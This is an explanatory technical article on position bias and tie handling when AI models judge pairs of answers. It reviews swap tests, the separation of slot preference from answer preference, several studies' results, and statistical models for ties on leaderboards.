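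| First prompt (X, then Y) | Second prompt (Y, then X) | What won both times |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Answer X |
| B | A | Answer Y |
| A | A | The first slot |
| B | B | The second slot |

In the second prompt the letter A stands for Y, so the software has to translate the letters back into answers before it compares the verdicts.

A judge without position bias can fail a single swap test by chance. A judge that flipped a fair coin for every verdict would fail on half of all pairs, choosing the first slot both times in a quarter of pairs and the second slot both times in another quarter. Bias shows up when one slot wins much more often than the other, or when the judge gives the same verdicts on repeated runs.

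### Preference for an answer and preference for a slot

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, use a finer scale that separates the two influences. Their judges choose among five verdicts, which count as a margin in favour of slot A: +2 if A is much better, +1 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if B is better. Let *q* be the judge's preference for answer X over answer Y, and *b* its preference for slot A over slot B. X is in slot A in the forward order and in slot B in the reverse order, so:

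- *v*<sub>forward</sub> = *q* + *b*
- *v*<sub>reverse</sub> = −*q* + *b*

Moving the answer to the other slot reverses the sign of *q* but leaves *b* unchanged, because *b* depends on the slot. Half the sum of the two verdicts is therefore *b*, and half the difference is *q*.

Suppose the verdicts are (+1, +1), meaning the judge rates slot A slightly better both times. Then *q* = 0 and *b* = 1. The judge favors neither answer, and whichever comes first wins.

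Now suppose the verdicts are (+2, 0). Then *q* = 1 and *b* = 1. The judge prefers X, but it prefers slot A just as strongly. These preferences add up in the forward order and cancel out in the reverse order. A pipeline that ran only the forward order would record X as much better, with a margin twice as large as *q*.

Under these equations, X wins in both orders if *q* is greater than |*b*|, and Y wins in both if *q* is less than −|*b*|. Between these limits, the answer in the favoured slot wins both times. With *b* = 1, an answer ahead by 1.5 wins from either slot, but an answer ahead by 0.5 wins only from slot A. Position therefore breaks near-ties as well as exact ties, and it decides more pairs when the bias is larger.

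The method treats the five verdicts as evenly spaced, and its estimates can be wrong at the ends of the scale. If *q* = 2 and *b* = 1, the forward verdict should be +3, but the judge can only answer +2. The reverse verdict is −1, so the formulas give *q* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, which understates both.

Gondara and colleagues showed each judge 500 pairs in both orders. The average *b* was −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, a mild preference for the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, a strong preference for the first. The correlation between each judge's *q* and the quality gap in earlier GPT-4 scores was 0.44 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for Qwen and only 0.10 for Nemotron, whose verdicts mostly reflected position.

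A second test put the same text in both slots 4,000 times, so any verdict other than a tie had to come from position. DeepSeek called a tie in 95.8% of cases, Qwen in 99.6% and Nemotron in 42.3%. Nemotron's average verdict was +0.92, close to its *b* of +0.89 on different answers. Qwen, despite its high tie rate, still favoured the second slot when the answers differed. Exact copies may be easy to recognise, so a judge that handles them well can still have a position bias on texts that are only similar.

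### Fifteen judges on 22 tasks

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the swap test on 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, all released by the end of 2024. The questions came from MTBench, which has eight tasks, and DevBench, which has 14. About 40 models supplied answers, and the judges compared each answer with a fixed baseline answer to the same question. The study covers more than 150,000 judgments and uses three measures.

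*Repetition stability* is the share of verdicts that match the most common one when a judge receives the same prompt three times. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer after the two answers switch positions.

*Preference fairness* gives the direction of the bias, from −1 if the first slot always wins to +1 if the second always does. Let *p* be the number of pairs in which the judge favours the first slot and *r* the number in which it favours the second. The formula multiplies each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs and takes the difference:

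*r* × *r*/(*r* + *p*) − *p* × *p*/(*r* + *p*)

This simplifies to *r* − *p*, which the measure scales to between −1 and +1. If a judge is consistent on 80 of 100 pairs, favours the first slot on 15 and the second on 5, its preference fairness is −0.10.

The following results are for six of the judges.

| Judge | Stability, MTBench | Consistency, MTBench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, MTBench | Fairness, DevBench |
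|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o gave the same verdict nearly every time it saw the same prompt, but it changed its choice in about a quarter of MTBench pairs when the two answers were swapped, so chance is not the main explanation for these changes. The preferred position also depends on the task. Claude-3.5-Sonnet showed almost no position preference on MTBench but favoured the second answer on DevBench.

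Four of the judges also picked the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in each position. In this test, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.68, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0.70 to 0.34. The length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt had very little effect on consistency.

The quality gap between the answers mattered much more. Shi and colleagues found that judges became less consistent as the gap narrowed, both for pairs and for lists of three. This fits the idea that position acts as a tie-breaker, but part of the relationship follows from how they measured the gap.

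The gap is calculated from the judges' own verdicts. A model's win rate is its share of consistent wins plus half of its ties and inconsistent pairs, and the gap is the distance between this rate and 50%. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs and the model wins all of them, its win rate is 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%, so the largest possible gap is 30 points. In general, the gap can't exceed half the consistency, so a large gap guarantees high consistency, whatever the true quality of the answers. Stronger evidence has to come from a study that makes the choice harder without relying on the judge's verdicts.

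### Making the choice harder on purpose

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, did this with 7,609 questions in Italian. Each question had two possible answers, and five models had to choose one in both orders. There were three levels of difficulty:

- At the low level, the model saw a passage containing the correct answer, along with a plausible wrong answer.
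- At the medium level, the answers were the same but the passage was missing.
- At the high level, both answers were irrelevant to the question, so the model had no good reason to choose either.

The table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose the target answer when it came first than when it came second. A negative number means the model chose it more often when it came second. At the high level, neither answer is correct, so the target is one of the two irrelevant answers.

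| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 37.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2.1 | 15.3 | 35.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 1.1 | −12.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2 | 1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.1 | 3.3 | −17.9 |

For all five models, the effect of order grew with each step in difficulty. When the models could see the passage, four of them lost about two points or less when the correct answer moved to second place. When both answers were irrelevant, the shift was between 18 and 54 points. Three levels of difficulty are too few to establish that the growth is exponential, as Labruna and colleagues describe it.

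The prompt required the models to choose an answer even if neither seemed right. Some still gave replies that the software could not read as a choice, including in about a quarter of Llama's cases at the high level. The results at that level therefore reflect both position bias and failures to choose.

The models were also tested on two sets of human judgments. One consists of 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Only one reply in each pair had persuaded the original poster, and the models did not see the original post. All five models picked the persuasive reply far more often when it came second. Gemma's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 82.3%, and Phi-4's from 17.8% to 82.0%. On the other set, pairs of long answers to general questions, four of the five did better when the preferred answer came first.

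Even if an AI judge's preference for one slot is constant, order matters more in close comparisons. In a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that the first answer wins is the sigmoid of the sum of its quality lead and a position term. The table uses a position term of 1 in favour of the first slot.

| Quality gap | Better answer wins from first slot | Better answer wins from second slot | Difference |
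|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (either answer) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 points |

The bias is the same in every row, but it rarely changes the winner when the gap is large. A constant bias cannot explain everything, however, because Phi-4 favoured the second slot at the medium level and the first at the high level. Its preference must also depend on the type of question.

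### Why published measurements disagree

Newer judges still have this problem, but estimates of its size vary widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judges with a suite called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, for a total of 19,500 judgments. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality. The table gives the share of pairs for which a judge's verdict about the two answers changed when their order was swapped.

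| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The increase from easy to hard supports Shi and colleagues' finding without the same circularity, because the gap here does not come from the judges' verdicts. When Feng and colleagues had another model write the hard answers, Qwen3-4B's rate barely changed, from 38.8% to 38.6%.

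These rates include more than position bias. A change from "X is better" to a tie counts as inconsistent, and so does a change caused by random sampling. Feng and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times with two judges and got almost the same overall rates, but this does not show that individual verdicts were stable, because a judge choosing at random would also have a very stable overall rate. In the last row, different people judged the two orders, so the 33.2% reflects disagreement between people as well as any effect of order.

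Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on 1,000 pairs of news summaries. They switched off random sampling and reported which slot the judges chose. The next table shows how often the judges chose the second slot in both orders, using three denominators.

| Judge | Pairs in which the second slot won twice | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs counted as biased | Share of pairs in which one slot won twice |
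|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68 | 6.8% | 47.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 273 | 27.3% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 794 | 79.4% | 87.4% | 99.9% |

The count of biased pairs excludes ties and pairs in which the judge chose the same answer in both orders. All three percentages for GPT-4o-mini are correct, but they measure different things. The first is how often the second slot won regardless of which answer was in it, and the other two show which slot benefits when something goes wrong. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 look almost equally biased by the middle percentage, but as a share of all pairs, Claude's rate is nearly three times as high.

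The task can matter even more. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and found almost no position bias, with a position term of +0.05. Their judges compared answers made up of true and false statements, and the better answer was the one with more true statements. Summaries give a judge less to count, and 16 systems had summarised the same articles, so many pairs were probably close. The +0.05 estimate comes from only three sets of 30 answers, and the prompts also differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to the task alone.

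The same study shows that a strong judge can have a clear preference for the first answer and still rank answers correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 had a position term of +1.36, which means the first of two equally good answers would win about 80% of the time. Its verdicts still identified all five of the best answers in the one set it judged. The fit used both orders of every pair, and a clear quality gap separated the top five from the rest.

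Gondara and colleagues cite one 2026 report that put the bias of frontier judges at 0.04 or less and another that found more than 0.10 in judges used in production. These figures may not use the same scale as their own *b*, which runs from −2 to +2, so they can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's −0.33.

The mix of close and clear pairs also has a large effect on how often a judge fails swap tests. Suppose a judge changes its choice on 60% of close pairs and 2% of clear ones. If a tenth of the pairs in a test are close, it fails 7.8% of swap tests. If half are close, it fails 31%. In more than half of the MTBench comparisons, at least 12 of Shi and colleagues' 15 judges gave the same verdict, which suggests that many of the benchmark's pairs are easy. The pairs in a pipeline that chooses among several drafts by one model are more like those in SAGE's hard version.

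Averages can also hide opposite biases. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 20% of pairs and whichever comes second in another 20%, its average position preference is zero, but position still decides 40% of cases. When GPT-3.5-Turbo chose among three answers, its preference fairness was −0.05, close to perfect, but its consistency was only 0.34. A useful report gives the share of all pairs whose verdict changes with the order, the direction of the change, how ties were treated and some measure of how close the answers were.

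### Causal attention and position encoding

Most language models do not process the two answers in the same way. They use *causal attention*, which lets a model use only earlier words as context when it processes a word. The judge can therefore use the first answer when it processes the second, but not the reverse. Models also use a *position encoding*, which supplies information about where each word stands in the text, and the second answer is usually closer to the point where the judge writes its verdict. Swapping the answers changes both the context available for each answer and its position, so the design does not guarantee the same result.

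Some researchers have directly changed how models handle causal attention and position encoding. Shi and colleagues describe these interventions as effective, and cite the one in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. They add that such methods require access to a model's internals, which companies do not provide for closed models such as GPT or Claude. Users of those models can only change the prompt or correct the verdicts afterwards.

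Causal attention explains why order can matter but not which slot a judge will favour. The same judge can favour the first slot on one task and the second on another with no change to its architecture, so training and the task must also affect the preference. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models learned from online debates that strong arguments often follow the weaker ones they rebut. That would explain why all five models favoured the second reply on the Reddit pairs, but the study did not test this explanation.

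Feng and colleagues point to unstable criteria as a cause of inconsistent verdicts. For the same question, a judge may favor detail when comparing one pair of answers and brevity when comparing another. When they had a judge write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair, inconsistent verdicts fell by 16.1%. Panels of several judges were usually somewhat more consistent than their best member. Debates between copies of the same model often increased inconsistency. For Qwen3-4B on the easy version, a debate raised the inconsistency rate from 12.9% to 33.4%.

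The labels may also matter. Labruna and colleagues discuss an earlier study of multiple-choice questions that attributed most inconsistency to a preference for certain letters, such as "A", rather than to the option's position. An ordinary swap test cannot separate these explanations because the first answer is always labeled A. A developer could separate them by also swapping the letters, which takes four prompts per pair instead of two.

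Removing all of these asymmetries would still not produce a winner between equal answers, for the same reason that a blind, deterministic rule cannot pick between Amara and Bilal.

### How listing order selects training data

Position bias can also affect what a model learns. Many developers collect several responses to each prompt, have an AI judge pick the best, and train a new model on the winners. Gondara and colleagues studied this method with 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. In one format, the judge compared every pair of responses to a prompt once, and the response with the best average result won.

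The software paired responses in list order, so with four responses, the first was in slot A in all three of its comparisons, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none. A judge's preference for either slot therefore added up over the tournament. List order was almost uncorrelated with quality (0.05), so each position should have won about 25% of the time. Instead, DeepSeek selected the last response for 44.6% of these prompts, and Nemotron selected the first for 67.5%.

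A company that had an AI judge compare job applicants this way would have the same problem. If Amara applied first, she would be in slot A against everyone else. A judge like Nemotron would then favour her in every close comparison, and the final ranking would not show that the order of applications had helped her.

The effect on the trained models was much harder to detect. Gondara and colleagues trained models on responses that DeepSeek had selected through the tournament and four other formats. When each format kept the better half of its selected responses, the tournament models beat models trained on random responses according to three of four evaluation judges. No format clearly beat another. With 300 test prompts and three training runs per condition, the experiment could have missed modest differences. It shows that listing order can strongly influence which responses enter a training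 set, but not that the resulting model is noticeably worse.

### What two orders can identify

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, although the cost can be small. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full run of SAGE, with its 19,500 judgments, costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model. Randomising the order and judging each pair once costs less. Over many pairs, this prevents any one system from benefiting systematically from its position, but position still determines the outcome of each close pair, and the result doesn't show this.

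Zhang and colleagues prove that both orders together can separate preference from position. They work with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability that X wins divided by the probability that Y wins. If *θ* stands for the judge's preference for X and *β* for its preference for the first slot, then:

- X first: log-odds = 2*θ* + 2*β*
- Y first: log-odds = 2*θ* − 2*β*

The sum of the two log-odds is 4*θ* and their difference is 4*β*. With only the first order, the data give *θ* + *β* but not either value separately, so a strong preference for X and a strong preference for the first slot would look the same, however often the developer repeated the prompt.

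Suppose X beats Y 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Averaging the two log-odds removes the position bias *β* and gives odds of about 3.67 to 1, so X would win about 79% of the time without the bias. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 75%. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such averages generally do not fit the standard model of paired comparisons. A developer who wants to estimate quality scores should therefore include position in the model rather than average the verdicts before fitting the scores.

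Developers often see only the verdicts, not their probabilities, so they need many pairs to estimate the bias. The estimate can also be too small. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, their method estimated a bias of 1.40 for a judge whose true bias was 2.0. The method also assumes that each judge has one fixed bias, which is doubtful for judges that favour different slots on different tasks.

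Cai and colleagues show that position bias can be detected without presenting every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, with the first-named answer placed first in each prompt. Adding the three log-odds cancels the quality scores, because each answer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the three position terms remain, so a nonzero total reveals the bias.

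Even a fixed listing order can be used to estimate position bias. If X is always listed before Y and Z, and Y before Z, an unbiased judge's log-odds for X over Y and for Y over Z should add up to its log-odds for X over Z. If position adds a constant bias, the sum includes it twice and the log-odds for X over Z include it once, so the difference equals the bias. The tournament's schedule therefore contained some information about position, but only on the assumption that the effects of quality and position are additive. Judging each pair in both orders requires fewer assumptions.

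Some designs cannot separate position bias from model quality. If a company compares new models only with old ones and always puts the new model first, every new model gets the same advantage from its position. No loop of comparisons can reveal this advantage, because each loop adds the position term as often as it subtracts it. Showing some of the pairs in the other order would reveal it, but collecting more data of the same kind would not.

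A successful swap test also does not show that the judge chose the better answer. A judge that prefers long answers can choose the longer one in either position. In the decomposition, this preference is part of *q*. Xu and colleagues found that when two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate one every time.

Comparisons alone provably cannot separate a judge's preference for length from answer quality when each answer has a fixed length. A model that assigns long answers higher quality scores makes exactly the same predictions as one that assigns the judge a stronger preference for length. In 48 sets of real comparisons, the data contained no information about how to separate the two, even after the number of comparisons grew 26-fold. For the five judges with the clearest preference for elaborate answers, a majority vote over both presentation orders found 61% of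 the best answers, no more than counting wins did. Removing the part of the scores related to length raised this to 85%.

That correction worked because length was unrelated to quality in this test. On a set of real summaries where people preferred longer ones, the method found 52% of the best summaries without the correction and 43% with it. To measure the preference for length itself, Xu and colleagues wrote short and long versions of the same content and had the judges compare them. Like the swap test, this works because it changes one feature and keeps the rest of the answer constant.

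Correcting for position can also leave a pipeline without a winner. In the (+1, +1) example, the judge has no preference once the slot's effect is removed, so the pipeline needs another rule to pick the winner.

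## What happens when a judge may answer "equal"

An AI judge that finds two answers equally good can report a tie if its prompt offers a verdict such as "Equal". The judge then abstains on that comparison, and whoever uses the verdict has to decide how much a tie counts. Leaderboards and training pipelines count ties in different ways, which can change which model ranks first and what a new model learns.

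### Two hundred news articles in both orders

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how judges use the option to answer "equal". Four language models summarised 200 Guardian science articles from July to October 2025. At first, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. The researchers then had the models revise their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article, and the longer summary's share fell to 57%.

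Four judges compared every pair of summaries of the same article, 1,200 pairs in total, each in both orders. The prompt had two layouts. One put the article before the summaries, next to the first slot, and the other put it after them, next to the second slot. Four judges and two layouts make eight settings.

Under forced choice, the judges picked the same slot in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs, so their preferred summary changed with the order. The slot next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight settings, although in one of them the difference was only one percentage point. For example, with the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%. With the summaries first, it chose the first slot in both orders on 7% and the second on 26%. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first, because it favoured the second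 slot in both layouts.

Zarei and colleagues interpret position as a fallback that the judge uses when it must choose between summaries it can barely separate, since they have the same length and similar content. Pairs with changing verdicts were barely more alike than pairs with a stable winner, though this account might lead one to expect a clearer difference. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1, the pairs with changing verdicts averaged 0.876 and the stable pairs 0.868. In three of the eight settings, the pairs with changing verdicts were slightly less alike.

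The researchers respond that nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, so every choice was hard. That may be right, but it only makes the similarity data compatible with the fallback account. Similar wording is also a poor measure of equal quality, because a single wrong number can ruin a summary while barely changing its wording. Experiments that deliberately made the choice harder, such as the one by Labruna and colleagues, support the account better.

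### Adding "equal" to the prompt

If the judge may answer "equal", a swap test can also produce an "equal" verdict in both orders or in only one. Zarei and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if the same slot wins twice or if the judge answers "equal" in only one order. They call the share of such pairs *total order disagreement*. Two "equal" verdicts count as consistent, although they leave the pair without a winner.

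Adding the option to answer "equal" to the simple prompt raised total order disagreement in six of the eight settings. With the article first, for example, GPT-5-mini chose the same slot in both orders, and so changed its winner, on 27.1% of pairs under forced choice and 12.8% with the option. But with the option it also answered "equal" in just one of the two orders on another 26.4% of pairs, which brought total disagreement to 39.2%.

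DeepSeek's choices changed when it was allowed to answer "equal", even though it almost never did. With the article first, it answered "equal" once in 2,400 verdicts, yet the share of pairs on which it chose the same slot twice rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, and the share of verdicts for the first slot rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. The wording of the prompt may explain part of this, since only the forced-choice version includes an instruction to pick the marginally better summary if the two seem very close. Chance is an unlikely explanation. In the other layout, where the researchers repeated some runs, changing the prompt altered 13% of DeepSeek's verdicts, while repeating the same prompt altered about 4%.

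Judges also differ in how often they call a tie. On the same summaries, the share of "equal" verdicts ranged from 0% for DeepSeek to 26% for GPT-5-mini with the article first. The share can also vary with reasoning effort within one model. GPT-OSS-120b answered "equal" in 12.7% of verdicts at low effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high, in a single run at each level.

### Adding a written analysis

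Zarei and colleagues then combined the "equal" option with what they call *reflection*. The judge first writes an analysis of each summary on its own, without naming a winner. It then receives both analyses and compares the summaries on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The next table gives total order disagreement for four versions of the prompt. Its last column gives the share of comparisons in which the same summary won in both orders when the judge had the "equal" option and the analyses.

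| Judge | Comes first in prompt | Overall, forced choice | Overall, with "equal" | By criterion, forced choice | By criterion, with "equal" and reflection | Consistent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Article | 28.0% | 37.7% | 73.8% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries | 45.9% | 42.8% | 82.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article | 27.1% | 39.2% | 40.3% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
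| GPT-5-mini | Summaries | 48.6% | 57.2% | 49.9% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article | 25.2% | 38.6% | 32.8% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries | 23.7% | 31.4% | 34.1% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article | 53.2% | 69.8% | 40.3% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries | 32.7% | 30.8% | 37.5% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

The combination reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with forced choice by criterion. This baseline favors the combination, because in seven of the eight settings judges disagreed with themselves more when they had to choose on each criterion than when they made one overall choice. Compared with the overall forced choice, the combination lowered disagreement in seven settings and raised it in one, GPT-4o-mini with the article first. This comparison is also rough, because it compares four verdicts per pair with one.

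Allowing judges to answer "equal" also left far fewer comparisons with a winner. The same summary won in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, while judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67%, even though the prompt asked them to use ties sparingly. A judge that always answered "equal" would have no order disagreement, so a low disagreement rate means little unless the researchers also report how often the judge names a winner.

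Even some of the remaining verdicts were unreliable. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it chose the same slot rather than the same summary 42% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected from random choice. Most judges had little trouble with fluency, usually answering "equal" in both orders. Informativeness produced the most winners but also the most disagreement, a median of 42.7% across the eight settings.

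No person judged these summaries. A verdict that changes with the order of the summaries must be wrong at least once, so the test can find errors without human labels. It cannot show that the consistent winners were better, or that people would consider the tied summaries equal.

### Ties that hide a real difference

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, did use human labels. They studied a different bias, in which judges reward answers that display citations, source titles or blocks of evidence. In one set of pairs with otherwise identical content, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time. Developers can tell a judge to ignore such features, and the study tested how this affects the verdicts, using five prompts of increasing strictness.

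The researchers distinguish three kinds of tie. If two answers have the same content, a tie is correct. If people also see little or no difference in quality, a tie is a reasonable expression of uncertainty, which the researchers call a *calibrated tie*. If people agree that one answer is better, a tie loses information.

To measure this loss, the study used 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair reached the correct conclusion, but only one had citations, and that one left out or weakened a step in the reasoning. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With the mildest prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it in 2% of verdicts and Claude in 11%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

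The strictest prompt was a stress test that required ties, so the results from the next strictest are more informative. Under that prompt, Claude still chose the complete answer in 71.5% of verdicts and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 79.0%, and the rest were ties. Claude called a tie on 42 pairs and DeepSeek on 33, but people had marked only five of each judge's tied pairs as ties. In a separate test with one right and one wrong answer, the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time, so a developer who checked only for obvious mistakes would have missed the problem.

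A two-step method restored nearly all the lost verdicts. The first step turns each answer into a standard record that leaves out citations and states the conclusion, the reasoning and any missing support. The second step compares the records. Five judges then chose the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of verdicts. The method cost more than five times as much as a single prompt. Because the record explicitly notes missing support, much of the judging may happen in the first step.

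Without human labels, we cannot tell whether the summary judges' many "equal" verdicts are correct or whether the judges missed differences that a reader would notice.

### Ties from a coarse scale

A judge can also produce ties when it scores answers one at a time. In Gondara and colleagues' study of training data, three judges scored responses on several scales, and the pipeline kept the highest-scored response to each prompt, choosing at random if several shared the top score. The table shows how often responses tied for the top score, and the result for the tournament, in which the judge compared all pairs.

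| Format | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 60–66% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 40–47% |
| Tournament | 4–10% |

The choice of scale affected how often ties occurred far more than the choice of judge. Ties still occurred on a 0–100 scale because the judges gave 75% to nearly 100% of their scores in multiples of five. They also used some values much more often than others, so the scale distinguished responses only about as well as one with seven to twelve equally used levels. The tournament produced few ties, but position bias decided many of its comparisons.

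Kendall's *τ<sub>b</sub>*, a common measure of agreement between rankings, can hide this problem. Suppose the true order of three responses is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b but rejects c. It has ordered two of the three pairs correctly and tied the third. The simpler measure *τ<sub>a</sub>* divides by all three pairs and gives 2/3, while *τ<sub>b</sub>* uses a smaller divisor when there are ties and gives about 0.82. Yet a pipeline that picks randomly between a and b finds the best response only half the time. In the study, the accept-or-reject format scored highest on *τ<sub>b</sub>* for two of the three judges but lowest on *τ<sub>a</sub>* for two.

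### Ten matches on a leaderboard

Many leaderboards rank language models by pairwise matches, in which a person or an AI judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. Suppose model X plays ten matches against model Y and wins four, loses one and ties five.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 4 / 5 | 80% |
| Count each as half a win | (4 + 2.5) / 10 | 65% |
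| Count only outright wins | 4 / 10 | 40% |

Suppose a third model, Z, also plays ten matches against Y, winning seven and losing three. Its win rate is 70% under every rule. With the same verdicts, X ranks above Z if the leaderboard drops ties and below Z if it counts each tie as half a win.

Leaderboards differ in how they treat ties. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings* excludes them from its head-to-head win rates. Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, gives each model a unique rank based on its score, even when the difference from the next model is uncertain. A separate "rank spread" shows the best and worst ranks the model could plausibly have.

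A statistical model can instead treat a tie as an outcome of its own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two ways to do so. Both extend the *Bradley-Terry model*, the standard model of paired comparisons, which gives each competitor a positive strength *λ*:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *λ<sub>i</sub>* / (*λ<sub>i</sub>* + *λ<sub>j</sub>*)

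This leaves no probability for a tie. The *Rao-Kupper model* of 1967 assumes that a judge cannot perceive a difference below some threshold. A parameter *ν* of at least 1 represents the threshold, and a higher value makes ties more likely:

- P(*i* beats *j*) = *λ<sub>i</sub>* / (*λ<sub>i</sub>* + *νλ<sub>j</sub>*)
- P(tie) = (*ν*² − 1)*λ<sub>i</sub>λ<sub>j</sub>* / [(*λ<sub>i</sub>* + *νλ<sub>j</sub>*)(*λ<sub>j</sub>* + *νλ<sub>i</sub>*)]

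The *Davidson model* of 1970 keeps the ratio of the two win probabilities equal to the ratio of the strengths. Its *ν* can be any number from 0 upwards:

- P(*i* beats *j*) = *λ<sub>i</sub>* / (*λ<sub>i</sub>* + *λ<sub>j</sub>* + 2*ν*√(*λ<sub>i</sub>λ<sub>j</sub>*))
- P(tie) = 2*ν*√(*λ<sub>i</sub>λ<sub>j</sub>*) / (*λ<sub>i</sub>* + *λ<sub>j</sub>* + 2*ν*√(*λ<sub>i</sub>λ<sub>j</sub>*))

Some texts write *ν* instead of 2*ν*, which changes the value of the parameter but not the model. Rao-Kupper with *ν* = 1 and Davidson with *ν* = 0 are the same as Bradley-Terry.

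Both models can fit the ten matches exactly, with probabilities of 40% for a win by X, 50% for a tie and 10% for a win by Y. But X is 4 times as strong as Y in the Davidson model (with *ν* = 1.25) and about 2.45 times as strong in the Rao-Kupper model (with *ν* ≈ 3.67). Without ties, X would win 80% of matches under the Davidson model and 71% under the Rao-Kupper model. We cannot tell from these ten matches which model is right, so modelling ties still requires an assumption about what they mean.

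### What a draw says about two models

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that two models are equally good. The Elo rating system, which comes from chess, treats ties the same way. A player's rating changes by *K*(*y* − *E*), where *y* is the result (1, ½ or 0), *E* is the expected result and *K* sets the size of the adjustment. A model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.76. If *K* is 32 and the two models tie, the stronger model loses about 8 points and the weaker one gains them.

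In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption. They used three sets of real votes on AI models, in which 30% to 40% of matches were draws. For each match, a rating system predicted the result and then updated its ratings. The researchers compared the normal method with one that left the ratings unchanged after a draw. Ignoring draws improved prediction accuracy by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the matches to predict still included draws. Removing the same number of matches at random did not help.

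Draws depended more on the question than on the models. They were 37% more likely for questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy and 35% more likely for those it rated as highly objective. A small difference between the two models' own ratings barely increased the chance of a draw. If both models correctly name the capital of France, a draw mostly shows that the question was easy. But the improvements in accuracy are small, and the difficulty ratings come from an AI model. The study supports giving draws less weight when updating models' ratings, but it doesn't support removing them from every win rate.

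### Recording a changed verdict as a tie

A judge that is not allowed to answer "equal" can still produce ties on a leaderboard. Evaluators often run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the judge picks a different answer each time. Gondara and colleagues evaluated their trained models this way, scoring a model 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both and 0.5 otherwise.

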